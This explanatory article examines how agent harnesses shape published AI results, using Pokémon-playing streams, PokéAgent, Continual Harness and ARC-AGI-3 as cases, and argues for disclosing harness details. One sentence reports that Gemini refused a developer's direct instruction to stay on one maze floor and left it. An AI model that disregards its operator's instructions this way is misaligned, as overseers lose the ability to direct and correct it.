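# Reporting standards for harness assistance in published AI agent results

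## What is a harness, and what help can it give an agent?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task over many steps, taking an action, getting the result back and choosing the next action. AI companies and researchers regularly publish results for agents, such as the share of software bugs an agent fixed or the time it took to finish a video game. The headline usually names a model, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.5. But a language model by itself only continues text. It cannot open a file or press a button, and it keeps no memory from one call to the next. Engineers call the software that handles these jobs for the model the harness. Harnesses range from software that does little more than pass messages back and forth to software that also reads the screen, plans the route and discards bad answers before they count toward the result. People who use published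 results to compare models, forecast AI progress or judge whether a model is dangerous therefore need to know how much of the work the harness did.

### Model, harness and agent

An agent is a model and a harness working together. The model is the trained network, which takes in text or images and produces output. The harness, which many papers call a "scaffold", is all the software around the model that builds its input, carries out its actions, stores its memory and determines when to retry or stop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, represents an agent as the pair A = ⟨M, H⟩. In that survey, the model M supplies language understanding, reasoning, planning and proposals for action, while the harness H shows the model its surroundings, executes what it proposes, keeps the records and checks the outcome. M can also stand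 for several models, since some harnesses send planning to one model and coding to another.

Researchers disagree about how much software it takes to make a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) applies the name only to software that does four things while the task is running: it keeps a loop of reasoning, action and observation going, gives the model tools, selects what enters the model's input, and has at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness by a single purpose, as an outside system that aims to give the model exactly the context it needs at every step. De Macedo's test is useful for sorting products but too narrow for interpreting published scores. A crude loop that feeds the entire history back to the model fails the test, but it still produces a score,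 and its crudeness partly explains that score. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is better for interpreting scores because it counts prompts, tools, interfaces, control logic, memory, retries and validators as parts of the harness.

"Harness" also has an older meaning. An evaluation harness is the software that assigns test tasks and grades the answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the agent harness, which lets a model act. For example, the "SWE-bench harness" is the evaluation harness for a test built from real software bugs. It applies the code an agent has written and runs the project's tests on it. A paper can describe its evaluation harness in detail without describing its agent harness.

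In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) exclude the model's weights and the environment, such as the codebase being repaired, from the harness. They concede that the boundary is not always sharp, because developers now train models partly inside particular harnesses.

### One step of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness first combines the user's request with the standing instructions for this model and details of the current folder, the writable folders and the available tools. It sends the resulting text, called the prompt, to the model. The model replies with a request to run a command that prints the README. This reply is only text, so no command has run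 yet. The harness recognises the reply as a tool call, runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times, and it ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call.

The prompt grows with each cycle, and every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. So the harness also has to track the prompt's length. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks the length after every tool result. If it is above a set threshold, the harness compacts the conversation, replacing the older part with something shorter, before calling the model again.

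Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, express the step in symbols. Let s(t) be the agent's full state at step t, including any stored memory. The harness applies a function c to this state to build the model's input. The model receives only c(s(t)) and produces an action a(t). The environment returns an observation o(t), and the harness computes the next state s(t+1) from s(t), a(t) and o(t). The model's weights are used only to choose a(t) given c(s(t)).

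Recovery from errors depends on the model as well as the harness. A harness can show the model an error message, but the model still has to work out what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that recovery is a property of the harness and not of the model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on its Gemini models, also suggests that the model matters. It found that changing the model within the same Pokémon harness strongly affected performance.

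### The kinds of help

Perception is often the first task a harness takes over from the model. A state parser is code that turns the raw environment, such as pixels or a program's memory, into text the model can use. In Gemini Plays Pokémon, a livestream on which Gemini played the video game Pokémon Blue, the harness read from the game's memory whether a map square was water, grass or a tree that the player could cut down. It gave Gemini these labels as text, so the model did not have to recognise the features in an image. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a significant advantage, since neither Gemini nor Anthropic's Claude read the game's screens well. A parser can also be very small, like the one in *PokéAI* (2025), which checks a single memory address to detect the start of a battle.

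A harness can also help with memory. Compaction relieves the model of keeping track of a long history and, in part, of judging what to keep. Early versions of Codex replaced the conversation with a summary written by the model; the current version uses a compressed, encrypted item that only OpenAI's servers can read. Codex also sends the model its private reasoning from earlier steps, so that it does not have to reconstruct why it ran a command. But memory help can also preserve errors. In the Gemini run, the harness summarised the history every 100 turns, and a false belief that got into a summary or a list of goals could take a very long time to remove, a problem *Gemini 2.5* calls "context poisoning".

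Tools do work that a language model does badly or cannot do. A code interpreter runs calculations that the model writes as code, and Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, verifies proofs. The model must still choose the tool and interpret the result.

With hand-coded navigation, by contrast, the programmer has already solved part of the task. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of video games, gives its Pokémon agent one tool for walking to a chosen spot and another for going to a doorway or other exit. The model can then get around a wall with a single instruction instead of planning each move. The makers of Claude Plays Pokémon, a similar livestream, went a little further. According to a list of changes that Levine quoted on LessWrong, they blocked their navigator from crossing tiles that send the player spinning, so the harness also handled a hazard that the model had no way to notice.

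Task knowledge can also be in the prompt, where it is easy to overlook because it is only text. The *Orak* prompt contains the rules of the game and small hints, such as which option to choose on the opening menu. With such a prompt, the model does not have to discover how the environment works. A prompt can also restrict a model. In the second Gemini run, the prompt instructed Gemini to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew of the game, partly because Gemini kept confusing this game with later ones.

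Some harnesses call a second model, or the same model again with different instructions. Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini read the same context as the player and pointed out errors. Claude Plays Pokémon had a similar critic. In *PokéAI*, a critic compares the result with the original task and can order another attempt. A critic takes over the job of finding mistakes. Even when the critic is the same model as the player, the developer has helped by deciding that the player needs a critic and by telling the critic what to look for.

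Ordinary code can also do the checking. In a chess competition on the platform Kaggle, illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had that model write a program for each of 145 text games to check whether moves are legal. When the player proposes an illegal move, the harness rejects it and asks again with a warning. This eliminated illegal moves in all 145 games, so the player no longer needed a reliable grasp of the rules. Lou and colleagues also let generated code choose every move, without calling a model during play. Across 16 one-player games, this code earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash deserves credit for writing the code, but the score doesn't measure how well the model itself plays.

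A larger budget of steps, tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) or time can help an agent without doing any of the task for it. The agent doesn't have to use them sparingly and has more room to recover from mistakes. OpenAI cites a cyberattack exercise by the UK AI Security Institute in which increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of the gains levelling off at 100 million.

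Finally, a person can step in. For First Proof, a challenge of ten research-level mathematics problems, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, and asked the model to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented. The developer of Gemini Plays Pokémon edited the harness during the game, adding a tool for boulder puzzles after Gemini had solved two of the four in one dungeon and slowed down on the rest. Here, someone other than the model noticed that the current approach was failing and chose a remedy. Although a person is not software, the intervention is as much a part of the conditions of the result as the code is. Agents can now edit the harness too, so Gertler and colleagues want a record of the harness at the start of a run, every material change during it, and its state at the end.

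### General-purpose and task-specific harnesses

A general-purpose harness contains nothing specific to the test at hand, while a task-specific harness contains tools, prompts or code for one game, benchmark or problem. One way to classify a component is to ask whether it would work on a different task. Codex's compaction would work unchanged on another codebase or on legal documents, but the boulder tool would be useless almost anywhere outside its dungeon. Gemini Plays Pokémon had both kinds of component, with periodic summaries that would suit any long task and map labels that suit one game, so it often makes more sense to classify the parts of a harness than the whole.

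The difference affects how far a success can be generalized. If an agent succeeds with general-purpose help, there is some reason to expect it to manage a new task of similar difficulty. With task-specific help, the success also depends on the developer's understanding of the problem, and a new task would require the developer to work out new help. Gertler and colleagues cite an older example from CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness made for the benchmark and 6.7% in AutoGPT, a general-purpose harness.

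Many harnesses fall between general and task-specific. In a second round of First Proof, the organisers ran ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alongside three harnesses. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that academic teams had designed these for mathematics, so they were specific to a field but not to any one problem. *AutoHarness* uses a general method to produce a separate program for every game. This removes the human labour from task-specific help, but the finished agent still plays with knowledge of the rules that a bare model would have to supply itself.

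A harness can also be tailored to a specific model more than to a specific task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that customising the harness for each model makes it hard to compare the models directly, even when no harness contains hints about the test.

### The score B(M, H)

Zhang and colleagues write B(M, H) for the score of model M in harness H on a given benchmark. A leaderboard that lists only a model's name and a percentage reports B(M, H) without identifying H. H has to include the budget and the retry rules, because changing either can change the score even when the model stays the same.

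A small example shows how much gets lost. Suppose one developer reports 60% for model M₁ in its own harness H₁, and another reports 70% for M₂ in H₂. The gap of ten points splits into two parts:

B(M₂, H₂) − B(M₁, H₁) = [B(M₂, H₂) − B(M₁, H₂)] + [B(M₁, H₂) − B(M₁, H₁)]

The first bracket compares the two models in one harness. The second is what M₁ would gain by moving to the other developer's harness. Both contain B(M₁, H₂), which nobody measured. If it were 62%, the models would account for eight of the ten points. If it were 72%, M₁ would be the better model in that harness and the published ranking would be the wrong way round. Either score is consistent with the published figures. Splitting the gap using B(M₂, H₁) instead could give a different answer, since a harness may suit one model better than another. These numbers are invented, but shifts of this size do occur. In an experiment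 by Zhang and colleagues, changing only the harness moved the scores of three coding models by 8.5 to 13 points.

Zhang and colleagues point out that, even without H, the figure describes an agent, and a customer who will use that same agent can take it at face value. The figure alone does not describe a model.

### What retries add

Retries can greatly raise a score without making the model any better at the task. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time fails three independent tries in a row with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so it has a 65.7% chance of succeeding at least once. For k tries with success rate p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so ten tries give this agent a 97.2% chance.

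These figures assume there is a way to recognise a correct answer. Without one, the harness has three answers and no way to choose between them, and if it submits one at random, the success rate is still 30%. An imperfect check gives a success rate between 30% and the rate with a perfect check. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and one in five wrong answers, and the harness submits the first answer that passes within three tries. The agent then delivers a correct answer 56.2% of the time and a wrong answer that passed the check 26.2% of the time.

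They also assume that the tries are independent and every task is equally hard. Anthropic notes that each task has its own success rate. If the agent solves half the tasks 50% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its average is still 30%, but three tries raise it only to 57.3%. If it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others, retries add nothing. A retry that comes with an error message can do better than an independent one, because the model has information about what went wrong.

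Evaluators have standard names for these quantities. Pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so the agent above has a pass@3 of 65.7% if its tasks are equally hard. Anthropic also uses pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which matters to a customer who needs the agent to work every time. The same agent's pass^3 is 2.7%. In best-of-n, the agent makes n attempts, and only the one a selector picks is scored. A selector that chooses at random scores pass@1 on average, and one that picks a correct answer whenever there is one scores pass@n.

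So a reader has to know who or what picks among the agent's attempts. In pass@k, the benchmark's own grader does, and it has access to the right answer. Users often have no such grader, and for them pass@k overstates what the agent can deliver. Sometimes they do have one, since anyone can check a formal proof with Lean, and an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. For some First Proof problems, people picked the best of a few attempts for OpenAI to present, so the result also reflects their skill. Their judgment was not perfect either. OpenAI at first thought its attempt at the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by the community.

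A pass@1 result can include retries, because a single scored attempt may contain any number of rejected moves, failed commands and fresh starts within the harness. The *AutoHarness* player, for example, gets one result per match, however many illegal moves the code rejected.

When success is easy to verify, OpenAI recommends that evaluators also consider the expected cost per successful solve. If tries are independent and cost the same, this is the cost of one try divided by the success rate. An agent that breaks into a system on 1% of tries, at $2 a try, costs $200 on average per success. An attacker may well be able to afford that, even though the agent would look like a near-total failure in a table of pass@1 scores.

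## How much help did the Pokémon-playing agents have?

Pokémon became an informal test of AI agents in 2025, when Claude, Gemini and GPT models played the games on public livestreams. To finish a game, a player explores a large map, talks to characters, solves puzzles and trains a team of creatures for turn-based battles. The player earns badges by beating gym leaders, then faces the Elite Four and the Champion. The results became known as the models' achievements. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 406 hours, and GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps. But the models played in very different harnesses. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the differences in games, harnesses and measures of progress made a meaningful comparison impossible.

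### What the harnesses provided

David Hershey of Anthropic built the harness for Claude Plays Pokémon. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, built the one for Gemini Plays Pokémon. GPT Plays Pokémon was also independent of the company whose model it used. The table shows what the three harnesses provided around mid-2025. It combines the comparison by Karten and colleagues with Zhang's project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), and Google's report *Gemini 2.5*.

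| | Claude Plays Pokémon | Gemini Plays Pokémon | GPT Plays Pokémon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Red | Blue | Red |
| Image | Screenshot | Screenshot with a grid drawn over it | Screenshot |
| Other information about the game | Location, walkable squares, state of the team | Location, state of the team and map details from game memory; text minimap of explored squares | Location, state of the team, money, colours of map squares |
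| Navigation | Pathfinding tool | Model plots the route or calls a second Gemini | Button presses, with a minimap the model builds |
| Memory | Summaries in files, knowledge base | Summary about every 100 actions | Goal tracker and notepad |
| Critic model | None listed by Karten and colleagues | Yes, every 25 turns | Unclear: Karten and colleagues list only "varied" |
| Changes by hand | Before the stream began, according to Zhang | Throughout the first run | Outside the scope of Karten and colleagues' comparison |
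| Best-known figure | 35,000 actions for a small part of the game | 813 hours, then 406.5 hours | 6,470 steps |

The sources for the Gemini column disagree in places. Karten and colleagues aim to describe each harness as it stood in mid-2025, and they credit Gemini's with a notepad, map markers and tools that the model wrote for itself. In June 2025, however, Zhang still listed note-taking as a possible improvement, and the model began writing its own tools only in his next game. Karten and colleagues also class all three streams as simple observe-and-act loops in which the model has no explicit way to evaluate its decisions, but Gemini had a critic, which Zhang's page calls Guidance Gemini. Even specialists writing about well-known projects seem to have mixed up two versions of one harness, so a description of a harness that keeps changing needs a date or a version number.

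Accounts of the navigation tools differ too. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, the LessWrong comparison from spring 2025, lists a pathfinding tool for both agents, while Zhang writes that Gemini, unlike Claude, had no automatic navigation tool. Both accounts are accurate, because "pathfinder" can mean two things. Claude picked a square on the screen and ordinary code moved the character there. Gemini could plot the route itself or pass the job to another instance of Gemini, which worked through a search method by reasoning alone. One such method is breadth-first search, which checks squares in order of their distance from the start until it reaches the goal.

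So Gemini did more of the route-finding than Claude did, but it also had other help. Zhang chose to give navigation a separate model call with its own instructions, and his code prepared the map that this second Gemini searched. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the pathfinder often reasoned over more than 100,000 tokens and found routes of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150. This is good evidence that the model could search a map supplied as text, but little evidence about whether it could have drawn the map from the screen.

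The figures in the last row of the table measure different things. All three projects froze the game while the model was thinking, so a total in hours depends heavily on how quickly the model responds. The projects also share no definition of a step, action or turn, and one harness may allow several button presses in a step where another allows one. GPT-5's 6,470 steps and Claude's 35,000 actions therefore cannot show which model played more efficiently. They also cover different amounts of the game, since GPT-5 finished it and Claude did not.

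### Changes during the first Gemini run

Zhang began streaming on March 28, 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the game on May 2, after 813 hours. He used this run to develop a harness in public, modifying it as difficulties came up. In mid-April, for example, he added the pathfinder, which enabled Gemini to solve a maze in the Rocket Hideout, an enemy base where it had been stuck. He added the tool for boulder puzzles near the end of the game.

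Zhang says that his interventions improved Gemini's general reasoning and were never specific hints, with one exception: he told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key, because of a bug in the original game. But *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* describes another specific instruction. When the Rocket Hideout confused Gemini, Zhang told it directly to stay on one floor and solve the maze there. Gemini refused and left the floor, so the instruction probably contributed nothing to the result. Still, the two accounts don't match, and only a log of every change and message would show how many other interventions there were.

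The second run began on May 22 with a finished harness, and Gemini completed the game in 406.5 hours, almost exactly half the time of the first run. Nobody can work out from these two totals how much the harness contributed. Zhang had also switched to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second run, Gemini went through the Seafoam Islands, a difficult optional dungeon that it had skipped the first time, which would have made the run longer. There was also only one run of each kind, in a game where luck can add or save many hours.

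For the second run, Zhang also adopted a stricter rule about intervening. He would step in only if a limitation of the system left Gemini stuck, which might take him weeks to conclude, and he would then fix the harness and restart the game from the beginning. Any completed game would therefore have used a single harness throughout, which someone else could describe and, at least in principle, run again. In the first run, the harness changed during the game, so no single version was used from start to finish.

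### Letting the model write its own tools

*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhang then replaced the specialists he had written by hand with general tools, starting with Pokémon Yellow Legacy, which Gemini finished on hard mode in August 2025. The model could now define its own helper agents, run code and edit a notepad. It used these tools to build pathfinders and battle advisers without being told to. In Pokémon Crystal, which it completed in November, it solved a puzzle with several switches by writing a table of their possible states in the notepad.

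Throughout the run, the model also revised what it had built, and most of the revisions affected a few navigation and battle components. Against the Elite Four in Yellow Legacy, it needed 18 to 20 attempts at each of the four opponents, and it beat the Champion on the fourth try. Between attempts it rewrote the instructions for its battle adviser, sometimes adding rules and sometimes cutting them back, and eventually split the adviser into a main agent with several named checks.

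This shifts a good deal of credit from the developer to the model, since a pathfinder that Gemini writes is partly evidence of what Gemini can do. But the harness still mattered. Zhang chose which general tools to offer, and people watching the stream still revised the system prompt and built-in functions by hand and made repairs between runs. On Crystal, Gemini spent days on one puzzle because it had skipped a conversation containing the missing hint. The developers had to address unchecked assumptions like this, among other failures.

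A tool that the model writes can also do harm. In Yellow Legacy, Gemini was trying to fly to the Power Plant and wrote a program to work through the menu of destinations, then saved a note to trust the program's output. The harness ran such programs only if the model put the word "tool" in its list of buttons. Gemini put "Down" there instead, so the harness pressed Down without running the program. Gemini treated the program as working and sent the same request 842 times. The loop lasted 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours, and ended only when Gemini had scrolled through every city and found that the Power Plant was not on the list. A stricter check in the harness would have caught the mistake on the first turn, and a more attentive model would have caught it soon afterwards.

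Two models also played Crystal in the same harness. Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in roughly half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro, using about 60% fewer tokens. The largest difference arose in a lighthouse full of pits, where both models got stuck. After running out of safer ideas, Gemini 3 Pro stepped into a pit and found that this was the way through. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept to its wrong assumptions and took 16,403 turns to get the next badge. Since the harness was the same, some of the faster progress must be due to the newer model, although a single lucky guess in the lighthouse could account for much of the gap.

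### Comparisons in a shared harness

The PokéAgent Challenge was meant to replace the streams with something more controlled. It began as a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, and its organisers have since made it a permanent benchmark. One of its two tracks measures how fast an agent gets through Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader, with 15 milestones on the way. Karten and colleagues compare several harnesses, including their own and those of the three streams, along five dimensions: information about the state of the game, tools, memory, feedback and any extra training of the model. They also ran five models in one harness, which had a pathfinder, a knowledge store and helper agents for battles, puzzles and checking whether an objective was complete.

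All the models had the same help, but their times varied widely. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone, but its runs took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. GPT-5.2 fell between the Claude and Gemini models. An average human player needed 1 hour 22 minutes. Unlike the streams, this benchmark lets the game run while the model thinks, so the times reflect both how well a model plays and how quickly it responds.

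Karten and colleagues also ran frontier models in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which are harnesses designed for programming. These agents had the screen, a map, a pathfinder and tools for reading the state of the game, but they lost track of where they were in the story and made false assumptions about what they had already done. The same models succeeded in the harness built for the game. This is strong evidence that the harness matters here, and in particular that maps and pathfinding are not enough without some way of keeping a plan over thousands of decisions.

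The competitors' entries show that describing a harness by one feature can mislead. A team called Deepest gave its agent no map data from the game's memory, and its pathfinder used only squares the agent had already seen. But the team also supplied pictures of the buildings the agent had to find and a guidebook that listed where to meet its rival and which starting Pokémon would have an advantage against the first gym leader. Deepest's agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, finished in 2 hours 4 minutes and took 649 steps, the fewest of any team. The winning team, Heatz, took 1,608 steps but only 40 minutes. Its language model did not play during the final run, but had earlier broken the task into parts and written scripts for them, which Heatz used to train small, fast neural networks.

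*Continual Harness* comes closest to a crossed comparison, since it tests three Gemini 3 models in several harnesses. The minimal harness provides the screen, a text map, the buttons and a generic prompt. The self-revised harness starts out the same, but at regular intervals the model reviews a record of its recent play for failures such as walking in circles. It then edits its own prompt, helper agents, skills and stored notes without restarting the game. An expert harness, built by hand, adds a pathfinder, a damage calculator and a list of objectives. Karten and colleagues ran each combination at least three times. For Emerald, they report the median cost of the model calls and the share of milestones reached, out of 31 that go up to the third gym.

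| Model | Minimal harness | Self-revised harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 in the best variant |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3–13% at a similar or higher cost |

For Pro, self-revision cut the cost by about 40% but had little room to raise the completion rate, which was already near the maximum. Flash's best variant, which started with a harness from an earlier run and kept revising it, did only slightly better than the minimal harness and cost more. Flash-Lite lost between 7 and 17 percentage points with each version of the added machinery. Whether the harness helps therefore depends on the model, and testing only Pro or only Flash-Lite would suggest opposite conclusions about the self-revised harness.

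The choice of model made a much larger difference. In the minimal harness, Pro was 78 points ahead of Flash-Lite, which suggests that Pokémon results reflect more than the harness builder's skill. But the finding covers only these three models, and every harness supplied a text map, so it doesn't show how Pro would have done without one.

Measured in button presses, the self-revised harness closed most of the gap between the minimal harness and the expert one. Much of the improvement came from navigation. Routes from Pro's own pathfinding programs were at first nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible route, but this excess soon fell below 10%. The expert harness kept its lead inside gyms, where dialogue and battles matter more. The results for Pokémon Red are harder to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. In the main text, the variant that inherits a harness and keeps revising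 it is ahead of the fresh start at every milestone. In an appendix, the same variant falls behind the fresh start and then behind even the minimal harness, after the agent stopped using the helpers it had inherited.

### What "minimal" still includes

The text map in the minimal harness helps the agent a lot, because the agent does not have to recognise walls in an image. Code reads the game's memory and marks each nearby square as open ground, a wall, a ledge, a character or something the player can interact with. It also gives the player's position and the direction the player is facing. In the terms of the previous section, the map is a state parser. Karten and colleagues justify it by arguing that a human can read the same information off the screen and that current models reason poorly about space. But the map also covers a narrow strip of squares just beyond the edge of the screen,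 which a human player could not see. The agent has no walkthrough, pathfinder or stored notes.

*Witness* (2026), a benchmark of puzzle games with unfamiliar rules, uses "minimal" more strictly. It compares three set-ups. The full harness gives the model an exact text version of the board. The second set-up removes the text and leaves an image of 64 by 64 pixels. The third, called minimal, is a bare loop with only the raw pixels. The minimal harness in *Continual Harness* would count as a harness with perception help under that scheme, so two papers can report scores for a "minimal harness" that measure quite different abilities.

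Karten and colleagues found that, without a harness, frontier models completed effectively 0% of the PokéAgent speed track. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in dialogue. Two months later, *Continual Harness* reported that Gemini 3 Pro reached 98% of a longer list of milestones in the same game without a memory store, helpers or a pathfinder. The text map might explain the difference.

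The harness's help probably explains part of the agents' progress, because models in 2025 were very bad at reading the game's screens. At one stage of the first Gemini run, Zhang removed the images, and *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model did roughly as well without them. It was playing almost wholly from text. *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold*, an extension of Hershey's harness, includes a critic with instructions to trust data from the game's memory, to trust the model's general knowledge of the game somewhat less, and mostly to distrust what the model thinks it sees.

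However, the map cannot be the whole explanation. The programming harnesses in the PokéAgent tests also supplied a map, and their agents still lost track of what they were doing. Flash-Lite had the same map as Pro but reached only a fifth of the milestones. The two studies also treated time differently. The PokéAgent game kept running while the model reasoned, whereas *Continual Harness* advanced the game by a fixed 120 frames at each step, which put a slow model at much less of a disadvantage. The PokéAgent paper also describes the failing set-up only as "raw model calls" and does not specify how much of the earlier play each call included. If an agent had no record of its last few moves, it would repeat failed actions even if it could see the game well.

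To settle the question, someone would have to run one model in one loop, with and without the map, and change nothing else. The *Witness* comparison does this for puzzle games. For Pokémon, the *Continual Harness* code may already contain what this test needs, because Gitpedia's project description, *Continual harness*, lists a second baseline called "simplest" alongside the minimal one. The published comparison uses only the minimal one. Until someone runs the test, the 98% is best understood as the score of a strong model that gets its surroundings in text.

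### Newer runs, and how the results reached the public

Progress since the first streams has been fast. By early 2026, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had finished Pokémon Crystal and Emerald between them, and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached Victory Road, the last cave before the Elite Four in Pokémon Red. In October 2026, *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measured how many frames of game time newer models needed to win the first badge in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 was the fastest, at about 160,000 frames, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at about 283,000 and Grok 4.6 at about 477,000. At about 60 frames a second, Opus 5 took roughly 45 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for the human record. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, never got past an early errand for Professor Oak.

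Frames are a better unit than steps or actions because they mean the same thing for every agent. Recording only which models reached the badge would have ranked the first three as equal. *SpeedrunBench* also has a mode in which an agent starts from Opus 5's recorded run and has 200 iterations to improve on it. A fast time in that mode is partly due to Opus 5.

The three models that won the badge can all process images, but that doesn't show that they played by sight. Gemini received a screenshot at every turn in 2025 and hardly needed it. For a result to count as vision-only, its developer has to state that the model received nothing from the game's memory, whether as a map, a list of coordinates or a label on the image.

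The public announcements of the first Gemini result included much less detail than that. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote, "What a finish! Gemini 2.5 Pro just completed Pokémon Blue!" In the post, which *Gemini 2.5 Pro plays Pokemon* reproduces, he thanked Zhang for creating and running the livestream but did not mention the harness. Zhang, however, asked readers not to treat the stream as a benchmark and explained that Gemini and Claude had different tools and received different information. Google's technical report, published two months after the announcement, describes the changes during the first run and the text that came from the game's memory.

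Press coverage varied in how much of this help it described. The Decoder explained the memory data, the text map and the two helper agents, which gave readers most of what they needed to judge the result. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* mentioned only "some light developer intervention" and described Gemini as playing mostly on its own. This understated the help, because the developer was building the harness during the run. When GPT-5 finished Red that August, TechRadar's headline credited OpenAI's latest model with finishing in half the time of the previous one.

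Leaving out the harness can also make a model look worse than it is. After Google's report came out, PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* supported that claim in its headline with the "more than 800 hours" Gemini took to beat the Elite Four. That total was for the first run and included the time Gemini spent in mazes before Zhang gave it a pathfinder. With the finished harness and a slightly newer model, Gemini took 406.5 hours.

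## Why did one model score 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test?

In September 2026, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that makes reasoning tests for AI, published two scores for one model on its benchmark ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. Neither harness gave the model a pathfinder or hints about the games, but they differed in memory. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also had compaction and kept its private reasoning from earlier steps. The Pokémon streams differed in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of one kind of help. The ARC-AGI-3 comparison comes much closer, because one organisation ran the same model on the same games in both harnesses.

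### The games and the scoring

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 small turn-based games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The agent gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and it can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. It has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so that general knowledge helps as little as possible. The model receives the grid as text, so the games don't test eyesight.

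The score depends on how few actions the agent needs compared with people. For each level, let h be the human baseline and a the number of actions the agent took. The level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck therefore scores 40%, while one that finishes all five with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%. The benchmark score is the average over all games, with a cap that stops very fast play on a few levels from making up for unfinished ones. So 62.7% does not mean that Astra finished 62.7% of the games.

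The human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. Until April 14, it was the second-best player's number of actions, a stricter standard, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of them finished it. That is why it says humans can solve 100% of the games. This doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%, and OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48%.

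The test counts only moves in the game as actions, not reasoning, tool calls or retries inside the agent. A harness can therefore do any amount of work between moves without directly lowering the agent's score, which makes the score quite sensitive to harness design.

ARC Prize divides the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses the 55 semi-private games to test commercial models through their APIs, which let outside software call a company's model. It calls these games semi-private because they pass through the companies' servers and could leak. ARC Prize uses the remaining 55 games, which are fully private, for a prize competition.

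### Why ARC Prize ruled out custom harnesses

The launch paper says that the official leaderboard will not use a harness. ARC Prize meant that every model would get the same short prompt and no tools, and that nobody could add software made for the benchmark. The leaderboard still used a harness in the usual sense of the word, since some software had to carry the grids and moves back and forth.

ARC Prize's main worry was overfitting, where a system does well on a test because someone prepared it for that test. A developer who has seen the public games can write their solutions into the harness. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. A developer can also add strategies that suit games of this kind. ARC Prize argues that in either case the score partly measures the intelligence of the people who built the harness. It wanted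 to test models as it tested people, who came to its testing centre without preparation or outside tools.

ARC Prize also gathered some experimental evidence. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. A team at Duke University built one that let the model run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. In a variant of a game called TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the models could read the grids well enough, and that gains from engineered harnesses on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

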